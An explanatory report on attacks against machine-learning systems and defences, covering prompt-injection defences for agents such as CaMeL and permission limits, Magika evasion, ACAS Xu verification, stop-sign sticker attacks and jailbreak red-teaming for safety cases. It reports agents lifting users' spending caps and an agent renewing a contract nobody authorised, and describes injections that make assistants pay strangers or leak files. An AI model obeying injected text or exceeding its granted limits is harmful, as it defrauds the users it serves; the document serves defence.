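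The table also overstates the benefit for spam, because it counts every attack on the ordinary filter as a success. Filters in use already stop much spam without special robustness, because developers train them on earlier spam. A defence against a known trick can still be worthwhile, even if it doesn't solve adversarial inputs in general. Gilmer and colleagues praise a filter designed to recognise deliberately misspelled words, because spammers were using that trick. Eykholt and colleagues report that Facebook's spam classifier comes after a long series of other checks, including some for automated activity and improper access.

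Robust training is easier to justify for fraud detection because one successful attack can be expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that one payment in 1,000 is an attack and that wrongly blocking a genuine payment costs a bank $2. Robust training then breaks even when a successful attack costs the bank about $290. The bank might therefore use a robust model for large transfers and an ordinary one for small purchases. Raff and colleagues exclude banks and governments from their general advice, along with companies whose models become part of other firms' products.

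Attackers can also practise without limit on software they run on their own computers, because rate limits can't protect it. Researchers took apart one such program, the antivirus Cylance, and found text that made it treat malicious files as safe when added to them. Raff and colleagues consider robust machine learning one of the few workable remedies. Robustness can be easier to achieve when the developer knows what the attacker will do. For example, a detector can be designed so that adding material to a file never makes the file look safer.

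### When the stakes rise after deployment

An owner may reasonably leave a classifier undefended, then later use it for something more important. Google's Magika classifier identifies file types, and its developers warned that they had not designed it to resist attacks. Gmail later adopted it, alongside other tools, to decide which specialised scanner should check an attachment for malware. If Magika misidentifies a malicious attachment's file type, Gmail could now send the attachment to the wrong scanner.

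In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found that changing a few bytes of a file fooled Magika, a component of Gmail's malware detection system, 90% of the time. With Gmail's permission, they also showed that such files could get through the whole system. The attack was easier because Google had published the version of Magika Gmail was using. Google has since deployed a defence against which a well-resourced attacker succeeds only 20% of the time, even when changing nearly four times as many bytes. Nasr and colleagues aimed to make Magika hard enough to attack that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system, rather than impossible to fool.

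Gmail had chosen Magika for its accuracy on ordinary files, which did not show how it would perform under attack. Nasr and colleagues suspect that many security systems contain similar components. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that a language model used for creative writing could also summarise patient records, where an error could do much more harm. Owners should therefore repeat the cost calculation whenever another system starts to rely on a model's output, even if the model has not changed.

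### Cheaper attacks in 2026

Attacks may not stay rare if they can be automated. Bullwinkel and colleagues use software that generates and varies attacks automatically. They also connected a jailbroken model to speech software to show how it could run telephone scams. FAR.AI's average price of $58 for a universal jailbreak came from an automated search too. These examples concern language models, and they don't show how often people attack spam filters or photo taggers.

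If attacks already cost almost nothing, as Samsinger and colleagues assume, few more people will try them when they get cheaper. Automation could still let each attacker open more accounts and send more inputs, which would raise the share of inputs under attack. This increase should be largest for classifiers that anyone can query and smallest for those that outsiders can't, such as network-intrusion detectors. Much of the extra traffic may be crude attacks that robust training does little to stop, so limits on accounts and queries are likely to be the better first response.

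A low attack rate measured in 2023 is therefore a poor basis for a decision in 2026. In the illustrative example, if errors caused by attacks cost the owner 100 times as much as ordinary errors, the owner would be right to skip robust training when one input in 10,000 is an attack, but not when one in 100 is.

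## Agents with tools: limiting the damage of a successful attack

An agent is a language model with tools, such as access to a mailbox, a web browser or a bank account. An agent fooled by a malicious message can act on it, whereas a fooled spam filter only lets the message through. For example, if an assistant can read its user's email and send money, a prompt injection in an invoice could make it pay a stranger.

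Developers can train a model to ignore injections or put a filter in front of it, but determined attackers usually get through. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and defeated most of them more than 90% of the time. Attackers can also try repeatedly, for example by sending many emails. Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, show that attacks in coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred (cited in Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*).

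OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker. Companies expect some customers to deceive their staff, so their software limits the refunds a worker can give. Designers who apply this approach to agents assume that some injections will succeed and reduce the damage per success, which is one of the three terms in the expected-loss formula.

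### How CaMeL separates the plan from the data

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known design of this kind, CaMeL, in 2025. CaMeL leaves the planning to a model that never reads the email, instead of trying to recognise injections. Suppose the user types "Pay the electricity bill that arrived today".

1. The planning model sees only this request. It writes a short program that finds the bill, extracts the account number and the amount, and makes the payment.
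2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. Only the interpreter can use the tools.
3. To extract the account number and the amount, the interpreter gives the email to a second, "quarantined" model. This model has no tools and can only return values of the type requested.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. Anything calculated from a labelled value inherits the label.
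5. Before each use of a tool, the interpreter checks the labels against a written policy, then allows or refuses the action.

The bill might contain a hidden instruction to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger and pay $5,000 into the stranger's account. The quarantined model may follow the instruction, but it can't forward anything, and no step in the plan does so. The model can still return the stranger's account number in place of the electricity company's.

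Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, proposed the two-model arrangement in 2023, but without the labels. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that CaMeL's developers found this gap in his design. The labels close it. For example, a rule in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) forbids any payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted text.

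That rule would also stop the genuine bill, because its account number and amount come from an email too. The owner therefore needs an exception, such as letting the agent pay saved payees up to a fixed amount and ask the user about any other payment. Without the user's approval, a forged bill could then at most cause the agent to overpay a real supplier.

CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated applications such as email and banking. It solved 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in place, compared with 84% for an agent without a defence. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens. Completing about a twelfth fewer tasks seems a modest loss for an assistant that handles money.

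In a test in *The Framing Gap* (2026), separating the two models also stopped an attack that training did not. Attackers reworded requests to make an agent leak a secret. They succeeded 21.2% of the time against an undefended model and 32.5% of the time against SecAlign, a defence that trains the model to ignore instructions in data. CaMeL prevented the leak because the model that read the attacker's page had no access to the secret.

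### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL guarantees that untrusted text can't add steps to the plan and that the interpreter will apply the owner's policy to labelled data, but not that the policy is right. Somebody has to write and maintain the rules, which Willison says he finds difficult even after two decades of working on application security.

The guarantee is also limited to the assistant's actions and doesn't cover the truth of what it writes. If the user asks for a summary of an email, an injection can still make the summary false, and the user may then make a bad payment by hand. CaMeL explicitly excludes this problem from its scope. The system also trusts whatever the user types, so a user who pastes a stranger's text into the request lets that text shape the plan.

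Some information can leak without appearing in any labelled value. Suppose a plan loads a web page only if a private email mentions a merger. The page's owner learns about the merger from the visit alone. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind in their own system.

Untrusted text can also influence which of the planned steps the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it writes a program with branches for everything it expects, such as closing a cookie notice. When the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, the agent followed its approved plan, clicked on the notice and went to the attacker's website.

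Labels and policies give little protection when an agent acts by clicking, because the same click could log in or delete a file, depending on what is on the screen. An assistant that pays bills should therefore use a payment tool with separate payee and amount fields that a policy can check, instead of clicking through the bank's website.

### Three things not to combine

A simpler rule doesn't require a special interpreter. Willison warned of a "lethal trifecta": an agent that reads untrusted content, has access to private data and can communicate with outsiders can be turned into a tool for stealing that data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this to other kinds of damage. It says that without human approval or some other reliable check, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

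- it processes untrustworthy input
- it has access to private data or sensitive systems
- it can change something or communicate externally

The email assistant has all three. Its owner could let it read mail only from known senders, although a criminal may have taken over a known sender's account. The owner could instead take away its access to the bank account and private mail, or let it prepare payments that only the user can approve. An agent may also switch between combinations during a job, for example by searching the web first and then losing its outside connections before it opens any private files.

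Unlike stealing data, stealing money doesn't require an agent that can read anything private. The agent only needs to read a stranger's email and have a payment tool. Meta's rule still covers this case because a bank account is a sensitive system, so a payment tool gives the agent two of the rule's three properties.

Reading can also be dangerous if the assistant opens links, because a web address can contain stolen data. Course slides from UT Austin cite EchoLeak, a flaw that let a single email make Microsoft Copilot leak files. ChatGPT checks whether opening a link would send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the link. OpenAI describes this as a narrow guarantee, which doesn't make the linked page trustworthy.

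The usual way around the rule is to have a person approve the action, but approval is only as reliable as the person who gives it. Meta warns that users may confirm an action blindly, and people who see dozens of requests a day tend to accept them all. An owner can keep approvals useful by reserving them for actions that could do serious damage.

### Permissions that grow with the stakes

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to identify the worst thing an agent can complete before somebody else has to make a decision. For the email assistant, an owner might set permissions like these:

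| Action | Worst likely result of an injection | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Read mail | A misleading summary | Automatic, without opening links |
| Draft a reply | A harmful draft | Automatic, but only the user can send it |
| Pay $10 | A loss of $30 a day | Automatic, up to $10 per payment and $30 a day |
| Pay $10,000 | A loss of $10,000, perhaps for good | Saved payees only, with approval from the user and a second person |

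The daily limit matters as much as the limit per payment, because a hijacked assistant could otherwise make a thousand payments of $10. The owner could also let the assistant take payee details from an email for small payments, where an error costs little, but not for large ones.

Suppose attackers send an assistant 100 injections a year and 5% of them work. If each success cost $10,000, the expected loss would be $50,000 a year. If the assistant could make only small payments and the user noticed each theft within a day, so that each success cost at most $30, the expected loss would be at most $150 a year. A developer would have to cut the success rate from 5% to 0.015% to achieve the same reduction by improving the model alone.

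Large payments need more than one approval. If the user wrongly approves one false payment in ten, the expected loss from $10,000 payments is still $5,000 a year. A second approver who independently misses one in ten would reduce it to $500. But if both people rely on the same forged invoice, they will tend to make the same mistake, so one of them should phone the supplier to check, using a number that didn't come from the email.

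The agent must not be able to change its own limits. Researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found that nine of the ten frontier models they tested bypassed users' policies and lifted spending caps, according to PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026). A bank or card issuer can enforce a cap that the agent cannot lift.

The operating system can enforce limits too. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) ran AgentDojo's banking and workplace-chat tasks on seL4, whose kernel controls which tools an agent may use, and compared two sets of permissions. Attacks succeeded less often under the stricter set. The model was shown the same list of tools in both cases, so the restrictions themselves must explain the difference.

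A spending cap doesn't control what an agent uses the money for. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that renews an expiring document-signing subscription so that it can continue its work. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, even though nobody authorised it to sign a new contract. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Put Corporate Card Spending Rules to the Test* (2026) describes the same weakness in company cards for agents, which issuers now design for uses ranging from a single transaction to a recurring budget.

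Companies also have to keep the checks they already had. Many have one employee add a supplier and another approve the payment, so that a fraudster has to deceive both. An agent with access to email, purchasing and payments can do both jobs, and PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that this can give one identity the powers that decades of financial controls kept separate.

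Retailers and banks began to introduce such limits in 2026. *AI Agents Payment Authority Pushed by Walmart and Banks* (Cross, 2026) reports that Walmart announced in October spending limits and purchase approvals for customers' agents. The payments processor FIS has called for virtual cards that work only with approved merchants. Several large American banks block unauthorised outside agents from moving customers' money at all.

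Keeping records is a weaker measure. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records what each party to a purchase saw, which helps settle disputes, but Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) points out that the protocol doesn't help when an agent buys something its user didn't approve.

### What the limits cost

People want agents because they can work out what to do without detailed instructions, and the limits described here restrict that ability. AgentDojo probably understates how much usefulness is lost. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing new information. They built a benchmark of 60 longer tasks that all require such changes and include helpful third-party instructions, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. Agents with defences that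 depend on an initial plan, including CaMeL, completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent.

For the email assistant, "pay the electricity bill" is easy to plan in advance, but "do whatever my accountant's email asks" is not, because the plan is in the email, which CaMeL's planner can't read. Letting the email's contents determine the actions would remove the protection.

These open-ended requests are also the easiest to attack. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that injections succeeded much more often when the user named no action and the choice of action depended on the content the agent read. An injected instruction then looks like part of the job. Some of the lost usefulness is therefore the same freedom that attackers exploit, and no design has yet preserved all of it for users while denying it to attackers.

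The cost varies with the work. Narisetty and colleagues, whose company sells security tools for agents, tested Progent, a defence that checks every tool call against a set of rules. They used a small open-weight model and eight user tasks from each application:

| Application | Attacks that succeeded, without and with Progent | Tasks completed under attack, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|
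| Banking | 19.0%, 1.9% | 31.9%, 31.9% |
| Workplace chat | 58.3%, 10.8% | 47.5%, 20.8% |

Progent stopped nine-tenths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded in banking without reducing the number of tasks completed, but it more than halved that number in workplace chat. It also needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model, because a model writes and updates its rules. An attack designed to make that model loosen the rules did no better overall than the standard one, though the researchers tried only one such attack, which may have been weak.

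Computer-use agents lose more performance. Foerster and colleagues' version of CaMeL kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. Its plans contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five for AgentDojo, because the planner had to prepare for many screens that never appeared.

OpenAI warns that strict limits may also push people towards tools with weaker controls by making legitimate work difficult. For example, if an approved assistant refuses every unfamiliar invoice, an employee may give a personal assistant the company's bank password. OpenAI suggests starting with a narrow purpose and expanding the agent's permissions as evidence grows that the limits work.

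An owner can give the assistant different levels of freedom for different tasks. It can plan freely while it searches the mailbox and drafts replies, since a person reviews the results. For payments, it can follow a fixed plan with saved payees and a cap. A request such as "do whatever my accountant's email asks" could then produce a list of proposed payments, and the user would approve the large ones individually.

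## Aircraft and road vehicles

Engineers who build aircraft and cars decide in advance how much evidence of safety a system needs, and they demand more when its worst possible failure is more severe. They do this because nobody can cap or reverse the harm from a mid-air collision, whereas a company can cap what a hijacked assistant spends and its bank can sometimes recover the money.

### Graded assurance

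Aviation engineers give each function of an aircraft a design assurance level from A to E, according to the worst effect its failure could have. For large aircraft, the levels usually go with these targets:

| Worst effect of a failure | Level | Highest acceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | A | 1 in a billion flight hours |
| A few deaths or serious injuries | B | 1 in 10 million |
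| Injuries, or much more work for the crew | C | 1 in 100,000 |
| Inconvenience or slightly more work | D | 1 in 1,000 |
| None | E | No limit |

Engineers can calculate such rates for hardware because they can measure how often parts break. Software fails when it encounters a condition its developers got wrong, so for software the level sets the amount of checking instead. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, has 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D.

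ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, has four automotive safety integrity levels, from A (the lowest) to D. The level depends on how badly a failure could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter, and how easily the driver could keep control. If a failure could kill someone and the driver could hardly prevent it, the level is D if the situation is common and A if it is very rare. The target rate for dangerous random hardware failures is below one per 100 million hours at level D and below one per 10 million hours at level C.

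Testing alone can't show that a system meets the strictest targets. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below one in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure. If 10,000 aircraft each flew 3,000 hours a year, that would take a century.

### How an attacker breaks the arithmetic

Engineers usually reach very low failure rates by adding backups. Suppose two units can each detect approaching aircraft, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, ten times better than level A requires. But one false radio signal might deceive both, so engineers can't just multiply the two probabilities. The combined failure rate is then at least the rate of successful attacks, and adding a third unit of the same kind wouldn't reduce that minimum. In the fleet of 10,000 aircraft, one successful attack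 a year would mean a failure rate 33 times the level A target.

A car function may also have a low integrity level because the dangerous situation hardly ever arises in ordinary driving, but an attacker can create that situation on purpose. One attack can also affect many vehicles, whereas a worn part endangers only one. An altered road sign may cause every passing car that runs the same software to misread it. If 5,000 such cars pass the sign in a day and the attack works on a tenth of them, one attacker has caused 500 failures.

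Engineers can still use the arithmetic if they assume that every part the attacker can reach has already failed, and then calculate the risk from the remaining parts. To do this, they need to know which parts one attacker could reach at the same time.

### What Reluplex proved about ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, outputs one of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The main design looks up the advisory in a table that needs more than two gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers built an early prototype of a possible replacement from 45 small neural networks that need less than three megabytes in total.

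The system has seven inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder
- the direction of the intruder
- the intruder's heading
- the speed of the aircraft itself
- the speed of the intruder
- the time until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation
- the previous advisory

Each network covers one combination of values for the last two, so it takes only the other five as inputs. It has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers, and about 13,000 parameters.

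Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if none of them had gone wrong, that would rule out only failure rates above about two in a million, and only for encounters like the simulated ones. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, used an exact verifier instead, which searches for any input in a stated region that breaks a stated rule. They checked ten rules, including these:

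| Rule | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set threshold (lower is better) | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| If the intruder is directly ahead, the output is never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
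| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the output is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, the output is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the output is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | False |

Reluplex proved three more rules, each for a single network. The first rule in the table took about 110 hours of computation. The second rule's 35 failures turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. A counterexample can therefore come from a mistake in the rule rather than in the network.

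These proofs cover far more than a certificate for a photograph does. The rule about an intruder directly ahead, for example, covers every encounter within a stated range of distances, angles and speeds. Engineers can write such a rule because each input is a physical quantity, whereas nobody knows how to write "this picture contains a stop sign" as a rule about colour values.

The proofs have two limits that matter against an attacker. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding errors don't guarantee a correct result. The proofs also assume the inputs are true. Many aircraft broadcast their positions by radio in messages that include no way to verify who sent them, so an attacker could report an aircraft that doesn't exist. If the false aircraft seemed to approach from the left, the network would output "strong right", as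 the rule requires.

### Checking the whole encounter

A network can satisfy every rule about single advisories and still steer an aircraft into a collision, because an encounter involves a long series of advisories. To rule this out, engineers have to verify the whole control loop, meaning the networks together with the movement of both aircraft.

One method divides the possible relative positions of the aircraft into small cells. For each cell, a verifier finds every advisory the network could give there. The engineer then calculates everywhere the aircraft could be a moment later and repeats the process for those positions. If no sequence leads to a collision, the system is safe under the assumed limits on how the aircraft can move. Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer, who had both worked on Reluplex, used this approach in 2019 to prove the safety of networks modelled on the ACAS X family.

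In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022), Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran worked backwards from collisions and found encounters in which the prototype's original networks let the aircraft collide. This happened even with perfect sensors, instant obedience to each advisory, and an intruder that only flew straight. An attacker could therefore cause a collision by flying the right course, without deceiving the system. The 2017 proofs remain useful for finding faults in single advisories, but they don't show that the system is safe over a whole encounter.

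### How large a network verifiers can handle

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest comparison of verifiers. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer, so one that guessed would soon fall behind. α,β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound verifier, won.

The benchmarks included the ACAS Xu networks, vision transformers and VGG-16, a photograph classifier with about 138 million parameters and 14 million ReLU units. VGG-16 has about 10,000 times as many parameters as one ACAS Xu network, and far more units than the 100,000 that Cohen and colleagues gave as the limit in 2019. The time limits for all the problems in one benchmark could total at most six hours, a small fraction of the time Reluplex spent on its first rule.

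How hard a network is to verify depends on both its size and how many inputs the proof must cover. Today's tools can attempt a very large network if the permitted changes to the image are small enough, but they can fail on a much smaller one when the proof must cover a wide range of inputs. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

Rounding also remains a problem. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke a rule only when a small tolerance was allowed, so one tool could prove a rule while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample had to break the rule without any tolerance before it could overturn another tool's proof. But the organisers' computer also rounds, so the verdict on a borderline case can depend on the software that runs the network.

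### Stickers on stop signs

In 2018 a team led by Kevin Eykholt put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. An image classifier mistook it for a different sign in 84.8% of the video frames. Related stickers, meant to hide the sign from object-detection software, worked 63.5% of the time. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs had consistently fooled a commercial car's sign-recognition system in real driving conditions.

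Later tests on more cars gave a much lower success rate. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested four popular cars from 2023 and 2024. The researchers recreated three published attacks that hide a sign, including the 2018 stickers, and made two versions of each, designed against two public models. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed-limit signs, which gave 30 combinations of attack version, car and sign. The researchers drove past each altered sign three times.

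Only two of the 30 combinations worked, or 6.67%. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% on models the attacks weren't designed against. Both successful attacks were against the same car's stop-sign recognition and worked on all three drives. One used the 2018 stickers, which had worked on an unfamiliar model only 18.9% of the time in the original tests. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, worked on none of the four cars.

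An attacker who knows which cars use a road cares less about the average than about the best attack on each car. Failures on the other three models are little reassurance to an owner of the vulnerable one. The zeros are also weak evidence, because an attack that works 63% of the time still has a 5% chance of failing three times in a row.

### Why the success rates differed

Unlike the 2018 attackers, who knew the internals of the model they attacked, Wang and colleagues had no access to the cars' software and relied on attacks designed on public models, which might not have worked on the cars. An attacker who extracted a car's software might do much better.

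The studies also counted success differently. The earlier papers mostly counted video frames, but a driver only needs to know whether the car has registered the sign by the time it matters. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory until they passed it. When the researchers displayed a sign to one of these cars for a second and then removed it, the car still reacted as it passed the spot a minute later.

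This memory makes signs harder to hide. Suppose a car makes 20 independent attempts to detect a stop sign, and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign each time. The chance that the attack hides it all 20 times is only 12%. Wang and colleagues calculate that some attacks with published success rates of 50% to 90% would succeed at most 6.6% of the time against a car with such a memory, even if the attacker had full knowledge of the model.

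The same memory makes false signs easier to plant, because one mistaken detection is enough. An attack with a 10% probability of creating a false stop sign on each try would have an 88% probability of succeeding at least once in 20 tries, and the car might then brake hard for no reason.

Memory can't fully explain the low success rate, because the one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the vulnerable car had memory. Differences between the commercial and public models probably matter too.

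The test conditions may have favoured the cars. For safety, the researchers drove at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park, in bright sunlight. At that speed a car has about 22 seconds to detect a sign over the last 50 metres, compared with 4.5 seconds at 25 miles per hour. The study also covers less of the market than the researchers estimate. They apply their results to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four.

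### Maps, other sensors and fallback

The effect of hiding a stop sign from a car's vision system depends on the rest of the car. If the car only displays the sign on the dashboard, the driver can still see the real one. A driverless car needs another way to detect that it should stop.

A car can look up the positions of known stop signs on a stored map. Suppose the map contains 99% of all stop signs and the attack always fools the camera. If the attacker picks a sign at random, the car will miss it only 1% of the time. But an attacker who can look at the map will choose a sign that is not on it, such as one installed last week, and the map will give no protection.

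Radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, can detect crossing traffic whatever the sign looks like. Researchers have attacked these sensors too, as Wang and colleagues note, but those attacks require different equipment from a sticker. An attacker would have to deceive several kinds of sensor at once, which is much harder than deceiving two cameras that run the same model.

Designers also have to decide what the car should do when its sources disagree. Stopping whenever either the map or the camera shows a stop sign makes it harder to attack the car by hiding a sign but easier to attack it by planting a false one, and stopping only when both show a sign has the opposite effect. Slowing down gently is often better, because it gives the other sensors time to detect crossing traffic without causing a rear-end collision.

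A car that can't resolve a problem can usually pull over and stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying, so its fallback must be another safe way to fly. For a system like ACAS Xu, ordinary software could check each of the network's advisories against a few simple rules and switch to a smaller, fully checked table if an advisory broke one. Engineers would then need to prove only that the simple parts and the switch to the table are safe, which is far easier than proving everything about the network.

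### What the rules require

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the most general legal rule on the subject. According to the European Commission's page *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must have an "appropriate" level of robustness and cybersecurity, and must resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. Where appropriate, the technical measures must address adversarial examples. Providers may use backup and fail-safe plans to achieve robustness. They must declare how accurate their systems are, but the article sets no maximum success rate for attacks.

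These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as some biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. A type of system already on the market before the relevant date generally has to comply only if its design changes significantly.

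Article 15 does not apply directly to aircraft and cars, whose safety laws are in a separate part of the Act's list of products. Instead, the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules for those sectors, as *Article 108* provides for aviation. That duty has applied since 27 July 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is writing the rules for AI in aviation. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that assurance effort should be proportionate to the safety risk and to how much people rely on the AI. For example, a software tool may need no formal approval if someone independently checks all its output. The agency expects evidence of robustness in normal, abnormal and extreme conditions. It published detailed proposals in November 2025 and a further draft of its guidance in June 2026. None of these documents sets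 a numerical limit on vulnerability to attack.

For cars, the closest equivalent is ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary 2024 specification on AI safety in road vehicles. It extends ISO 26262 to faults and shortcomings of AI components. Developers who follow it set safety requirements for each component and argue from evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves deliberate attacks mainly to a separate cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, and sets no numerical limit on them either.

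A single limit for all systems would make little sense, because a success rate means little without a threat model. But without any numbers, a manufacturer and a regulator can disagree indefinitely about what "appropriate" means. Under Article 15, the Commission is to encourage common ways of measuring robustness. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) is a legal analysis written partly to help with that work. A draft ISO standard, 24029-3, covers statistical tests of neural networks and includes a section on measuring adversarial robustness.

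### Using a component without a proved bound

Some experts would keep machine learning out of safety-critical roles until it meets the same standards as other equipment. Meyers (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, argues that a model should be as safe as a toaster, a car's brakes or an aircraft's guidance system, and cites a 2023 finding that machine-learning systems fall far short of safety-critical standards. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical work because nobody can trace how they reach their outputs. It said in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that human operators must remain the only decision-makers. The arithmetic supports this caution, because without a proof or billions of hours of testing, an operator has no direct evidence that a component meets the level A target.

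EASA told Halldale that its proposed framework would at first restrict how critical an AI system's role can be, and would ban safety-related systems from learning while in use. This would limit the damage a failure can do without requiring any proof about the network. EASA points out that some AI applications make flying safer in ways that conventional methods cannot, so a total ban could also lead to deaths. No one has proved a bound on the errors of pilots or drivers either, but attackers can't test attacks on a copy of a person as they can on a copy of a network.

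EASA's approach is better, if engineers apply the limit strictly. They should assume that the attacker can choose the component's output, then check whether the rest of the system still prevents a death. A camera that shows speed limits to an attentive driver passes this test. A driverless car's sign reader may also pass, if the car can detect crossing traffic by other means and slow down in time. A driverless car that relies on its camera alone to find stop signs doesn't pass, even if every known attack on that camera has failed. The collisions in the ACAS Xu prototype show that a proof about the component isn't enough to pass either.

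## A safety case that turns jailbreaking effort into expected harm

Aviation engineers start with a tolerable failure rate and then work out what evidence would show that a system meets it. A developer can do something similar for a language model by writing a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete published method for making this argument about misuse safeguards. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models.

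Their case concerns an imaginary developer whose assistant, without safeguards, could help someone cause a disaster. Its top claim is that with safeguards the assistant adds less than a threshold T to expected harm, measured for example in deaths or dollars a year. Three narrower claims support it:

- The assistant can add that much risk only by helping novices along one identified route to harm.
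- The added risk along that route stays below T if the developer keeps the safeguards running and follows certain procedures.
- The developer does keep the safeguards running.

A novice is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt counts only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks.

The method follows five steps from the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. The developer states what the safeguards must prevent, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The institute recommends that outsiders gather some of the evidence or check it.

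### Measuring the effort

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask at each stage of the project. The developer hides these requests from the staff who build the safeguards, so that they don't tune the safeguards to the test.

A red team then tries to get the model to answer the requests. Each answer gets a score from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). For each red-team member, the developer plots hours spent against requests fulfilled, which gives an evasion-cost curve. If every request needs a new jailbreak, the hours keep rising with each request. If a member finds a universal jailbreak, most of the hours come before the first requests are fulfilled, and each later request adds few.

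The test should make evasion look easier than it would be for a real novice. Red-teamers can take the requests in any order and use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. The developer pays them well for success, and they own no shares in the company, so they gain nothing by letting the model pass.

Account bans need a separate test, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would have little time left to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, red-teamers keep their accounts but get a notice whenever they would have been banned, and the developer adds a time penalty for each one. A second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past identity checks. If a new account takes 20 hours and a red-teamer would have lost three accounts, the developer adds 60 hours. Experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the second team can't try, such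 as using stolen identities.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) includes real data on jailbreaking effort. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an early version of the company's filters on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four did so on all eight. Those four needed at least 33 hours each, and 50 on average. After getting through seven questions, they each needed at least three more hours for the last.

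### From hours to harm

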